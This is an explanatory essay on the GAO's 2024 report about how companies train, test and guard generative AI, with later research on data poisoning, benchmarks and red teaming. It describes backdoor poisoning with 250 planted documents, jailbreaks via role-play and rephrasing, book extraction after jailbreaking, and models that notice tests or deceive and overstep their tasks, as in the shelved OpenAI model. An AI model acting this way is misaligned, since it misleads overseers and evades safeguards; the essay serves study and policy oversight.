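# GAO-25-107651: the US Government Accountability Office's 2024 report on how companies train, test and deploy generative AI

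## What Congress asked for and how GAO produced the report

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) is a non-partisan agency of the legislative branch that audits federal programmes and investigates for Congress. On 22 October 2024 it published *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-25-107651), a 13-page report on how eight companies gather data for generative AI, test their models and guard them after release. The report is a technology assessment, GAO's term for a study that explains a technology and its effects to Congress. GAO described what the companies do or say they do, but did not measure whether these practices work.

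Congress once had a separate agency for such studies, the Office of Technology Assessment, but cut off its funding in 1995. GAO took up the work in 2002 and created a dedicated science and technology team in 2019. GAO's audits often include recommendations. Under its *Technology Assessment Design Handbook* (2021), technology assessments may instead include "policy options", which are possible actions that GAO lists without endorsing any of them, but these are optional. The 2024 report contains no recommendations and no policy options.

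Generative AI creates text, images, audio or video when a user prompts it, whereas older AI systems mostly classify or predict things. A large language model is a generative AI system that responds to plain-language prompts with text that reflects statistical patterns in the text it learned from. Training data is the material that a developer (a company that builds models and sells or releases them) repeatedly runs through a model to improve its performance. A model card is a document in which a developer describes a model's data, tests, intended uses and limits. GAO had covered most of these topics in *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, the first report in the same series, published on 20 June 2024.

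### The senators' letter

Both reports go back to a letter of 22 June 2023 from Senators Edward Markey of Massachusetts and Gary Peters of Michigan to Gene Dodaro, the Comptroller General, who headed GAO. In the letter, released by Senator Markey's office (2023), the senators asked for a detailed assessment of the harms of generative AI and of ways to mitigate them. They cited examples such as scammers who cloned voices, pornographic deepfakes and an eating-disorder helpline whose chatbot gave harmful advice. They also listed 13 questions. The first seven concern how developers build, test and secure their models. The rest cover the workers who label data, vulnerable users, environmental damage, federal agencies' own use of the technology and human extinction.

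Peters chaired the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, one of GAO's two oversight committees. GAO's 2017 congressional protocols rank requests from committee leaders above those from individual members, so his request had fairly high priority. GAO accepted it before the end of the month but had not yet decided on its approach or timetable, according to FedScoop's *Congressional watchdog agrees to take on generative AI assessment*.

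GAO then split the work into a series of technology assessments and an audit of federal use, according to *Generative AI Technology Assessment*, a project entry on the website of EPTA, a network of parliamentary technology assessment bodies. GAO set three questions about the commercial sector. The first report covered the technologies behind generative AI. The second, from October 2024, covered the other two questions: the practices and constraints that companies consider, and how they handle training data. In 2025, GAO published further reports on environmental and societal effects and on federal adoption.

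The table sets the senators' first seven questions against the six question-and-answer parts of the 2024 report.

| The senators' question | What GAO provided in October 2024 | Answered? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. How far do developers follow key practices for documenting and disclosing training data and model architectures? | The companies gave only high-level information about their data. An expert judged that model cards fall short of researchers' guidelines. Nothing on disclosure of architectures. | In part |
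| 2. What are the key practices for disclosing testing and auditing procedures, and do developers follow them? | A description of the tests that developers say they run, some with published results. No standard for disclosure, and nothing on audits. | In part |
| 3. How do commercial pressures affect the time for testing before release? | Nothing, beyond a remark that an evaluation may lead a developer to delay a release. | No |
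| 4. How can developers protect training data against data poisoning (tampering that changes a model's behaviour)? | A full part on the types of attack, the difficulty of detection and the defences. | Yes |
| 5. When can outsiders extract training data, including private data, from a model, and what can developers do about it? | Filtering of personal data before training, and one developer's tests for memorised personal information. Nothing on the conditions under which extraction succeeds. | In part |
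| 6. How can prompt injection or jailbreaking (prompts that get round a model's controls) produce harmful output, and what are the remedies? | A full part on how the attacks work and what developers do in response. | Yes |
| 7. How do developers keep attackers from stealing trained models? | Nothing. One developer mentioned "advanced security measures", but these concern data. | No |

One part of the report, on the limitations that developers face, matches none of the seven questions closely.

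GAO did not explain why the report leaves out questions 3 and 7. The senators had offered to adjust the scope, and under GAO's protocols its staff meet a requester's staff early on and later confirm in writing what the two sides have agreed, so the most likely explanation is that they agreed to narrow it. Both questions would also have been hard for GAO to answer, because a company is unlikely to tell a government interviewer that it cut its testing short to beat a competitor, and it has a reasonable excuse for not describing its defences against theft in public. The handbook tells GAO's teams to document what they leave out of scope but does not require them to do so in the published text, and the 2024 report does not disclose that the senators had asked either question.

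### Where the evidence came from

GAO interviewed representatives of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI. It chose them partly for the models they had built and partly because all eight had signed the voluntary commitments, non-binding promises on AI safety, security and trust that companies made to the White House in 2023. Seven companies signed in July, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), and eight more joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). GAO interviewed all of the July group except Inflection, and only Nvidia and Stability AI from the September group.

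The sample covers only eight of those 15 signatories. Developers that declined to sign, or that the White House never approached, may behave quite differently. The signatories also had a reason to present themselves well to GAO. They had promised new security testing and public reports on what their systems can and cannot do, and GAO was asking about much the same things. They had also promised to treat model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, as core intellectual property. This makes the silence on question 7 harder to understand, because GAO could have asked about theft as a follow-up to that public promise.

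GAO had little power to check the companies' answers, because its rights of access to records apply mainly to federal agencies. Under the U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records*, the Comptroller General can subpoena a private party's records only where GAO already has access to them by law or by that party's agreement. GAO mentioned no compelled records when it described its method. It relied on the interviews and on documents the companies had chosen to publish, chiefly model cards, white papers and guidance. When GAO asked about training data, the companies gave no detail beyond what those documents contained, and GAO wrote that it therefore could not evaluate how well they curate their data.

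The report's central term, "common practices", refers to things that developers say they generally do, and there is less evidence behind it than it may suggest. GAO identified practices as common in the industry after reviewing the developers' own literature and Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. An executive order is weak evidence of what companies do, because it sets out what an administration wants. GAO also gave no counts, so readers can't tell whether three of the eight companies follow a given practice or all of them do.

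President Trump revoked the order through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, about three months after GAO published the report, according to the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). The revocation does not undermine what developers told GAO in 2024, but the report's references to the order are not a reliable guide to current federal policy.

For attacks against models, GAO had a stronger source, a 2024 taxonomy of attacks and mitigations from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Elsewhere, the outside judgement comes largely from experts. GAO did not name them or state how many it consulted, where they work or how it found them, which is unfortunate because several of the report's most critical remarks are theirs. Subject-matter experts, who may or may not have been the same people, also commented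 on a draft, and GAO incorporated their technical comments "as appropriate".

GAO did the work between June and October 2024 but also used information it had gathered in related work since 2023. It did not date the interviews, so some of what looks like a description of practice in autumn 2024 could be a year older. GAO's first report listed the companies' models as of April 2024, including GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 and Llama 3. The company representatives had roughly that generation of systems in mind.

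### What the evidence can support

GAO wrote, "We did not evaluate the efficacy of these practices," and added that their efficacy may not be fully known. This is the report's main limit, but it weakens some statements more than others. GAO knows first-hand that companies keep details of their training data secret, because its staff met the companies and did not get those details. The developers' admissions that their models can produce false or biased output also deserve some weight, because a company has no commercial reason to invent them. Their accounts of their own good conduct are harder to verify. One developer, for example, said it embeds principles into its development process to ensure compliance with privacy, security and ethical guidelines. GAO did not name the company, so nobody outside GAO can check the claim against the company's products or record. Nearly every practice in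 the report is also described without naming the developer, so readers can learn what some leading developers say but cannot compare one with another.

GAO also restricted the report to text generation, in an endnote. The senators' request was broader. Its opening paragraph named the image generator Midjourney alongside ChatGPT, and fake pornographic images were among its first examples of harm. By GAO's count, five of the eight companies had image generation models by April 2024, but the report offers little help in judging how they test those models.

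In a June 2024 report, GAO promised that future reports would assess "best practices" for developing and deploying generative AI, a phrase also used in its project plan. Its October report instead described "common practices". GAO gave no reason for the change, but the new term fits the evidence better, because GAO had no measure of results and no comparison with alternatives to show which practices were best.

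There is a good case for a report that only describes. Under the handbook, a technology assessment may aim to describe a technology's status and the challenges to its development, and proprietary information may limit a study's scope. To test whether the companies' safeguards work, GAO would have needed access to the models, an agreed way to score them and much more time. Congress wanted answers while they were still useful, and GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) lists generative AI development among the topics on which the agency had moved to shorter, faster assessments. A plain account from a non-partisan body gives legislators a common vocabulary and a dated record of what the companies were willing to say. GAO promised no more than that, and stated that its evidence was sufficient for its descriptive objectives.

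People who read quickly could miss that GAO never checked whether the practices make a difference. GAO introduced them as practices that developers use "to facilitate responsible development and deployment", which implies that they help. It disclosed that it had not assessed their efficacy on the second page, but not in the key takeaways on the first page or in the web summary of *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which is as far as many busy congressional staff will read. There they will learn that developers run benchmark tests, employ multi-disciplinary teams and have people attack the developers' own models, and that the models remain unreliable and open to attack.

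## How developers collect, protect and disclose training data

Large language models learn from text, usually millions to trillions of data points, according to GAO. GAO groups the data companies collect by source: public information, data licensed from third parties, and data from users.

### Three sources of data

Developers get most public information by scraping, which means copying web pages automatically. They collect books, code, online encyclopedias and social media posts this way, usually up to a cutoff date. GAO pointed out that a page anyone can read is not necessarily in the public domain. Scraped text also contains personal details, from which models may learn facts about public figures and how names and addresses fit into a sentence.

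Companies license data that they can't easily scrape. GAO reported that they want long-form writing and conversations in different languages and on different topics, especially material that captures human emotion. Companies may also collect users' prompts, account details, IP addresses and locations. Some told GAO that they use this information to improve their products and that users can opt out.

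An opt-out protects only the people who find and use it. For *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), King, Klyman and colleagues read 28 privacy policies, notices and help pages from six companies that GAO had also interviewed (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). They concluded that all six appear to train on consumers' chats by default. The evidence on Amazon is thin, because its written policies do not mention AI training and the researchers had to rely on a notice inside the chatbot. Anthropic used to ask for permission first, but announced in August 2025 that it would switch to an opt-out, so its users now have less protection in this respect than when GAO published its report.

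The researchers found clear ways to opt out at Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI but none at Meta. Their findings on Google are inconsistent, since their table lists an opt-out but their text describes no clear way to use one. Business customers are better protected, because companies typically don't train on their data unless they agree to it. These findings come from what the companies publish, mostly as of May 2025, so they show only what the companies reserve the right to do with the chats, not what they actually do.

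### Filtering and memorisation

Before training, developers can filter out sensitive material, for example by excluding websites that collect personal information. An expert told GAO that how well this works depends on the type of information, and that an e-mail address is easier to find and remove than an identification number.

GAO did not explain why identification numbers are harder to filter out than e-mail addresses, but the difference is in their format. An e-mail address consists of some characters, an @ sign and a domain name, so a short search pattern finds nearly all of them and matches little else. An identification number is often just a string of digits. A US Social Security number has nine, but so does a US bank routing number, and an order reference or part number can too. People write Social Security numbers with or without hyphens, and other countries use other formats.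 Deleting every nine-digit string would damage a lot of harmless text, and searching only for the hyphenated form would miss many real numbers. A more accurate filter has to interpret the surrounding words, and it will sometimes get them wrong.

King and colleagues found that only Microsoft, of the six companies, described how it removes names, phone numbers and similar identifiers from chats before training. Other private facts have no fixed form, and a user who explains how they caught an illness may reveal a great deal without typing an identifier.

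Models memorise some of what the filters miss, which means they store it closely enough to reproduce it. One developer told GAO that it looks for memorised personal information through red teaming, in which testers try to make a model fail. GAO reported no results from these tests. Anthropic also trains its models not to repeat personal information from their training data, according to its privacy documents. This protection is weaker than filtering because the information may still be in the model, and the developer relies on the model not to reveal it.

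Experiments with books suggest that such safeguards can fail. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), researchers tried to extract copyrighted books from four commercial models and scored each attempt by how much of the book the model reproduced nearly word for word. They recovered 76.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3 without bypassing any safeguards. They extracted text from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet only after jailbreaking them. The jailbroken Claude sometimes produced almost an entire book, scoring up to 95.8%.

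Developers have since replaced these models, and a famous book is easy to extract because many copies and quotations circulate online. A model is much less likely to memorise a private person's address, which may appear only once. The books still matter for judging the developers' assurances, because the senators had asked when outsiders can extract training data, and researchers have now shown that they can do so on a large scale from products that were on general sale.

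### Data poisoning

Developers also have to guard against data poisoning, in which someone deliberately plants material in the training data. GAO described several forms of it. A targeted attack corrupts a chosen portion of the data. A backdoor attack hides a pattern in the data, which the attacker later shows the model to trigger a wrong response. A data injection attack adds new material to the training set. The categories overlap, since an attacker can inject new documents to create a backdoor. GAO's example of injection was a chatbot that learned from social media users and soon became offensive. GAO did not name the chatbot, but the description fits Microsoft's Tay, which the company launched and withdrew in March 2016.

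Attackers can tamper with training data without breaking into a developer's computers. Publishers of large datasets often distribute a list of web addresses instead of the content itself, and developers download the pages later. In the meantime, some of the domains expire, and a new owner can change the content. GAO wrote that an attack can be as simple as buying a small fraction of the expired domains.

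That finding goes back to a 2023 paper by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, which GAO did not cite. The paper concluded that attackers could poison public web data in practice. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) starts from that conclusion.

Dataset publishers can defend against swapped pages with an integrity check. The publisher computes a digital fingerprint of each page's content and includes it in the list. The developer recomputes the fingerprint after downloading the page and discards the page if the two differ. GAO described this confusingly as a way to "verify the addresses", but the check has to cover the content because the address stays the same when a domain changes hands. A harmless edit also changes the fingerprint, so the developer loses some good pages. The check can't help if a page was already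 poisoned when the publisher made the list.

GAO listed other defences against data poisoning, including regular data cleaning, diverse data, access controls, monitoring and benchmark tests. It had asked how commercial developers defend against poisoning, but it attributed none of these measures to any of the eight companies. Benchmark tests look particularly weak against a backdoor, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears in its input.

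### A fixed number of documents

Earlier research assumed that an attacker has to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more data, so an attacker would have to plant more documents to affect them. Until recently, this gave some reason to hope that the volume of data would protect large models.

In October 2025 Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, published a test of this assumption. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes: 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the learned numbers in a model). They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, designed to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained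 on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

The table shows how much the assumption matters by applying the 0.1% share to the study's figures for the smallest and largest models. It counts data in tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses an average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document.

| Model size | Training data | Documents needed at a 0.1% share | Documents that worked in the study | Their actual share |
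|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion tokens | about 7,100 | 250 | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion tokens | about 155,000 | 250 | 0.00016% |

The researchers also tested fine-tuning, the later stage of training that turns a model into a helpful assistant. There the backdoor made models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse, and its success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor.

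The study seriously weakens the case for relying on a dataset's size to protect against poisoning. GAO had noted that large datasets make poisoning hard to detect because there is so much to inspect. If the number of documents needed to poison a model stays roughly constant, a larger dataset also gives the attacker more places to plant them. But the study does not show that 250 web pages can corrupt a leading commercial model. Thirteen billion parameters is small by commercial standards, and nobody has shown that the number of documents stays constant for much larger models. The researchers also put the poison straight into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get it past the developer's filters.

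### What companies disclose about their data

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google cites the risk of poisoning as a reason for not disclosing more about its training data. The concern has some merit, since a detailed list of sources would help an attacker decide where to plant material, but it is a poor reason for withholding a dataset's size or mix of languages.

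The developers GAO looked at said that their training data are proprietary. Many said only that the data consist of information publicly available on the internet, and they did not disclose how much of it is copyrighted. An expert told GAO that developers had become less transparent about training data over time.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index can be used to test that opinion. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what each company discloses about its main model. The first edition came out a year before GAO's report. The table shows the average results, with training data scores listed separately.

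| Edition | Companies | Overall score out of 100 | Scores for training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Data 20%, data access 20% |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Data 34%, data access 7% |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.69 | Data acquisition 31%, data properties 15% |

The expert spoke to GAO in October 2024 at the latest. The most recent edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index at that time showed a large improvement overall and a smaller one in what companies disclose about their data, but outside access to the data itself had become rarer. Much of the overall improvement came from a change of method. For the first edition, the researchers searched for public information themselves. For the second, they asked companies to submit reports, and the companies disclosed information in them that they had never published. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) calculated in *The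 Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* that this new information added 14.2 points to the average score, about two thirds of the 21-point rise.

The expert may also have had a longer period in mind. In 2020, OpenAI published the mix of data sources used to train GPT-3, but in 2023, before the index existed, it withheld this information for GPT-4.

The fall in 2025 also calls for caution, because the researchers kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged and wrote 55 new ones. Some of the new indicators cover synthetic data (text that other models generate), which GAO had left out of its list of sources. The researchers also made several indicators stricter and scored four companies for the first time. The 2025 categories for training data are new, so their scores of 31% and 15% can't be compared directly with the previous year's 34%.

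Some evidence doesn't depend on the new indicators. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that its training data contained 1.2 trillion tokens, but gave no figure in 2025. The expert was probably too pessimistic about the year before GAO's report and more accurate about the year after it. Companies have disclosed little about their training data in every edition of the index.

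Five of the eight companies GAO interviewed appear in the 2025 index. Microsoft and Nvidia declined to take part, and Stability AI did not reply. Google and Meta scored 33% for disclosing how they acquire data, Anthropic 25%, Amazon 17% and OpenAI 8%. Meta scored 20% for disclosing the properties of its data, such as size and languages, and the other four scored 0%. IBM, which GAO did not interview, scored 100% in both categories. IBM sells mainly to businesses, which have more reason than consumers to ask what went into a model, but its score shows that a commercial developer can disclose much more than the eight companies told GAO.

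### Copyright and the courts

Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from being open about their data. GAO wrote that it was unclear whether developers may train on copyrighted material without infringement. Some developers argue that this is fair use, a doctrine in US law that permits some copying without the owner's permission, depending on factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. GAO also mentioned a tool that poisons training data to protect copyrighted work.

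US courts have since reached differing conclusions. In June 2025, two federal judges in California decided cases about books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge held that training on books was fair use but that keeping pirated copies in a central library was not. Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge ruled for Meta because the authors had not produced enough evidence of harm to the market for their books, but he said other authors might succeed with better evidence. Both decisions depended on the facts before the court, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) emphasises.

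The first appeals court ruling went against the developer, Ross Intelligence, which had built a legal search tool with material derived from the headnotes (short summaries of legal points) in Westlaw, a research service owned by Thomson Reuters. A trial court rejected Ross's fair use defence in February 2025, and the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit agreed on 29 September 2026. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, the appeals court held that copyright protects 2,243 of the headnotes and that Ross had not made fair use of them, because it was training a product to compete with Westlaw.

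It is not clear how far the ruling reaches. Ross's tool answered lawyers' questions with passages from existing court opinions and did not write new text. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the judges stressed that theirs was not a generative AI case, though copyright lawyers expect others to test the reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) takes the view that the ruling should worry those defendants, but Madigan writes for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. The ruling binds federal courts only in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands, and not those in California, where the two book cases were heard. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reports that the question remained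 unsettled as of 5 November 2026, so GAO's "unclear" is still correct.

### Laws that require disclosure

Two laws now require developers to publish some information about their training data, whether or not they win in court. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models on the EU market to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The EU AI Office's template for the summary covers the main kinds of source, including public datasets, licensed data, user data and synthetic data, and the web domains that supplied the most scraped material. Wan and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that the requirement had taken effect on 2 August 2025, with penalties due to follow a year later. They expected it to raise scores for training data in later editions of the index.

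From 2026, California's AB 2013 requires developers to post a high-level summary of their training datasets, with details such as the sources, the approximate amount of data, and whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information. The governor signed it in September 2024, a few weeks before GAO published its report, which does not mention it. King and colleagues expect the law to have a limited effect because it requires only high-level summaries and is hard to enforce. The information that companies gave GAO was also high-level, and it was not enough for GAO to judge how they curate their data.

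## How developers test models and guard them after release

After training a model, developers try to find out what it can do and what harm it might cause, and after releasing it they watch how people use it. GAO described five practices: benchmark tests, review by multi-disciplinary teams, red teaming, safety policies and monitoring. It separately covered the prompts people use to get around a model's safeguards.

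### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that developers use to score a model and compare it with others. GAO's table lists five: MMLU, MATH, GSM8K, GPQA and HumanEval. An expert told GAO that benchmark tests can help quantify how harmful a model may be, but these five measure only ability, so a model could do well on all of them and still give dangerous advice. Developers may also publish their competitors' scores next to their own to advertise where their models do better.

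Each of the five benchmarks now does little to distinguish the leading models. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are too close for it to rank them reliably. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 benchmarks and found 29 highly saturated. The table combines their findings with figures from the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's HAI institute, and *GPQA Diamond*, a results page from the independent testing company Vals AI.

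| Benchmark | What it tests | How leading models do |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | They match or exceed the human baseline. On a harder version, MMLU-Pro, the top 15 are within about 4 points of each other (Stanford HAI). |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | The top five score between 98.2% and 99.2% on a 500-question subset (Akhtar and colleagues). |
| GSM8K | Grade school mathematics | Anthropic already reported 95% for Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. |
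| GPQA | Graduate-level science | The top three score between 94.7% and 95.5% on the "Diamond" subset (Vals AI). |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks in Python | Akhtar and colleagues cite it as an example of rapid saturation. |

The list was more current when GAO published it. Vals AI gives the 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o scores of 50% to 54% on GPQA Diamond, which left plenty of room for improvement. By September 2026, the gap between first and third place was only about one and a half of the test's 198 questions, and Vals AI had stopped running it on new models.

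The count of 29 saturated benchmarks depends on how Akhtar and colleagues measured noise. They compare the gap between the first and fifth models with the gap expected by chance, but they treat a test of 500 questions as if it had only about 22 (the square root of 500), which makes more benchmarks look saturated. On the MATH subset, their saturation index is about 0.92 out of 1, but it would be only 0.14 if they counted all 500 questions. Even so, the top five models are only five questions apart, too few to rank them with confidence.

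### Leaked and faulty questions

The GAO report cites researchers' warnings that there are no common standards for evaluation, which makes results difficult to interpret, and that test questions can leak into a model's training data.

A small leak of benchmark questions into a model's training data can change its ranking. Suppose a model can answer 70% of a 1,000-question benchmark unaided. If its training data included 100 of the questions with their answers, and it gets all of those right, it scores 100 plus 70% of the other 900, which is 730, or 73%. That puts it ahead of a better model that scores 72% without having seen any of the questions. A developer that scrapes the web may pick up the questions by accident, and outsiders can't easily check because the companies keep the details of their training data secret.

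In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that it had put together in 2024. For each problem, a model has to fix a fault in an open-source program, and it passes if the fix satisfies tests that the model can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for stopping.

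One reason is that many of the problems are faulty. Software engineers audited 138 problems that an OpenAI model had failed to solve consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that reject correct fixes. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every problem except those 82 would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so most of the apparent room for improvement was not real.

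The other reason is leakage. OpenAI used GPT-5 to test whether GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had already seen the problems. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or the exact wording of some problems. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a parameter that the problem never mentioned, and the model recalled it from the program's release notes. OpenAI had good reason to be sure before publishing this, since it was criticising its own benchmark and models. But it did not establish how many points each model had gained from the leak, so nobody can correct the scores by subtracting those points. The research group Epoch AI also has doubts about the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* is labelled "Flawed".

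A developer's score is more useful if the developer explains how it prompted the model, how many attempts it allowed and how it checked for leaked test questions. Stanford HAI reports that unusual prompting makes scores hard to compare, and that some models did worse in independent tests than in their developers' own. Independent results are therefore a useful check. Epoch AI, for example, runs GPQA Diamond itself and compares its results with the scores that developers report. Keeping the questions secret makes leaks less likely but doesn't seem to prevent saturation. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, although they had only eight private ones.

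### Review by multi-disciplinary teams

The companies told GAO that a team evaluates a model before release. The team may include the model's developers, subject experts, lawyers and specialists in the social effects of AI. Some companies said these teams look at safety, sexual or graphic content and other harmful material, and their findings may lead a company to delay the release or correct the model. An expert cautioned that a developer may not evaluate all its models this way. GAO did not report who makes the final decision when the team objects to a release, which probably matters more than how many professions the team includes.

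Outsiders can be surest that a review has force when it stops a release. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond its task without checking back for directions (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). The decision was probably expensive, because OpenAI had expected to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex (The News International, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*, 2026).

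The case shows that a leading developer will sometimes give up a launch because of its own safety tests. Developers have little reason to publicise launches that went ahead despite objections, so the case doesn't show how often that happens. It is also unclear whether the people who stopped GPT-6.1 Astra were the kind of multi-disciplinary team that GAO described.

### Red teaming

Developers told GAO that for red teaming they employ experts in cybersecurity, responsible AI and fields such as law, education and healthcare. Several said they test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, for cyber capabilities and for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself without human help. In an easily overlooked note under a diagram, GAO reports that experts warned that red teamers may miss vulnerabilities and that developers may fail to fix the ones they find.

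A model that passes every test may still fail many times in wide use. Suppose testers try 3,000 prompts, chosen at random from the requests that users make, and the model never fails. If its true failure rate were 0.1%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no failures (0.999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times). So at the usual 95% confidence level, the test can't rule out a failure rate of about 0.1%, though the true rate could be far lower. GAO mentions one model with more than 200 million weekly users. If each of them sent it one prompt a week, a 0.1% failure rate would mean more than 200,000 failures a week.

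Attackers search for the rare prompt that works rather than trying prompts at random, and they can reuse and share any they find. Good red teamers search the same way, so if they have enough time and access and still find no failures, that is stronger evidence of safety than 3,000 random trials without a failure.

Red-teaming conditions vary a lot. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) compared six exercises, including tests of models from Anthropic, DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. They found no agreed definition of red teaming and no standard for reporting the results. Some testers with limited time kept attacking where the model was easy to break instead of exploring other risks. Examples of the harmful behaviour were published in only three of the six cases.

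Feffer and colleagues also listed questions that are useful for judging a developer's account. The questions cover which version of the model the team tested and with which safeguards, who was on the team, how much time and access they had, what counted as success, what the developer fixed, and how it checked the fixes. A developer that says only that experts red-teamed its model has not answered any of these questions.

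In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic described how they had let US and UK government researchers test their models and safeguards. According to CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*, the researchers found a way around Claude's safeguards so serious that Anthropic restructured them instead of patching them. Anthropic concluded that testers with deeper access can find more sophisticated vulnerabilities.

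Newer models can show signs of recognising that they are being tested, a problem that affects all these tests and that GAO did not discuss. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls it "verbalized metagaming" when a model reasons, in the notes it writes before answering, about how someone will grade or reward it. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in all settings. Developers can search a model's written reasoning for signs that it has recognised a test, but a model might recognise one without writing that down.

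### Safety policies and monitoring

Developers' privacy and safety policies cover topics such as selecting and using data and preventing harmful outputs, according to GAO. One developer said its training data policy emphasises diversity of gender, race and ethnicity, which GAO believes may make discriminatory outputs less likely. Outsiders can judge a policy more easily if it sets a threshold and commits the company to a specific action when a model reaches it.

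OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a policy of this kind. In August 2026 the company announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its next model, Astra. Under the framework, this means a model may be able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI expanded its safety tests and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Just under four weeks later it launched GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated critical. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes a staged launch, starting with a limited set of organisations, in which OpenAI kept the most powerful cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers. The threshold affected what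 OpenAI did, but OpenAI also wrote it, ran its own evaluations and decided which precautions were enough.

Developers told GAO that they monitor their models after release for uses that break their policies. One developer collects information from users who break its policies and bars them from its model. This approach often comes too late to prevent the first violation, and a barred user may return with a new account. It also works only if the developer runs the model on its own systems, a distinction GAO did not make. Meta lets people download its Llama models and run them on their own computers, where it can't see their prompts. GAO gave no figures on how many violations developers found, how quickly they found them or how many they learned about only from outsiders, which would help readers judge the monitoring.

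Developers have begun to monitor how their models behave as well as how users do. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that it monitors the full course of the model's work inside the company, including its written reasoning. Employees can use such a model only after it passes an evaluation of whether it behaves as OpenAI intends.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

GAO defined prompt injection as text from a user that may change a model's behaviour, and a jailbreak as a prompt injection meant to bypass the model's safeguards. In GAO's example of prompt injection, a user rephrases a forbidden request so that the model no longer refuses it. Another popular method is to tell the model to play a character who has no restrictions. Experts told GAO that such attacks require no advanced programming knowledge and may need only a well-written prompt.

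These definitions follow the 2023 edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks, which also treats a jailbreak as a use of prompt injection. NIST separated the two in its next edition, published in March 2025. In that edition, prompt injection exploits the way an application combines untrusted text with instructions from a more trusted source, such as the application's designer. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get round the limits on what a model will produce, and it need not involve prompt injection. The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, makes much the same distinction. Under NIST's newer definitions, GAO's example of prompt injection is a jailbreak.

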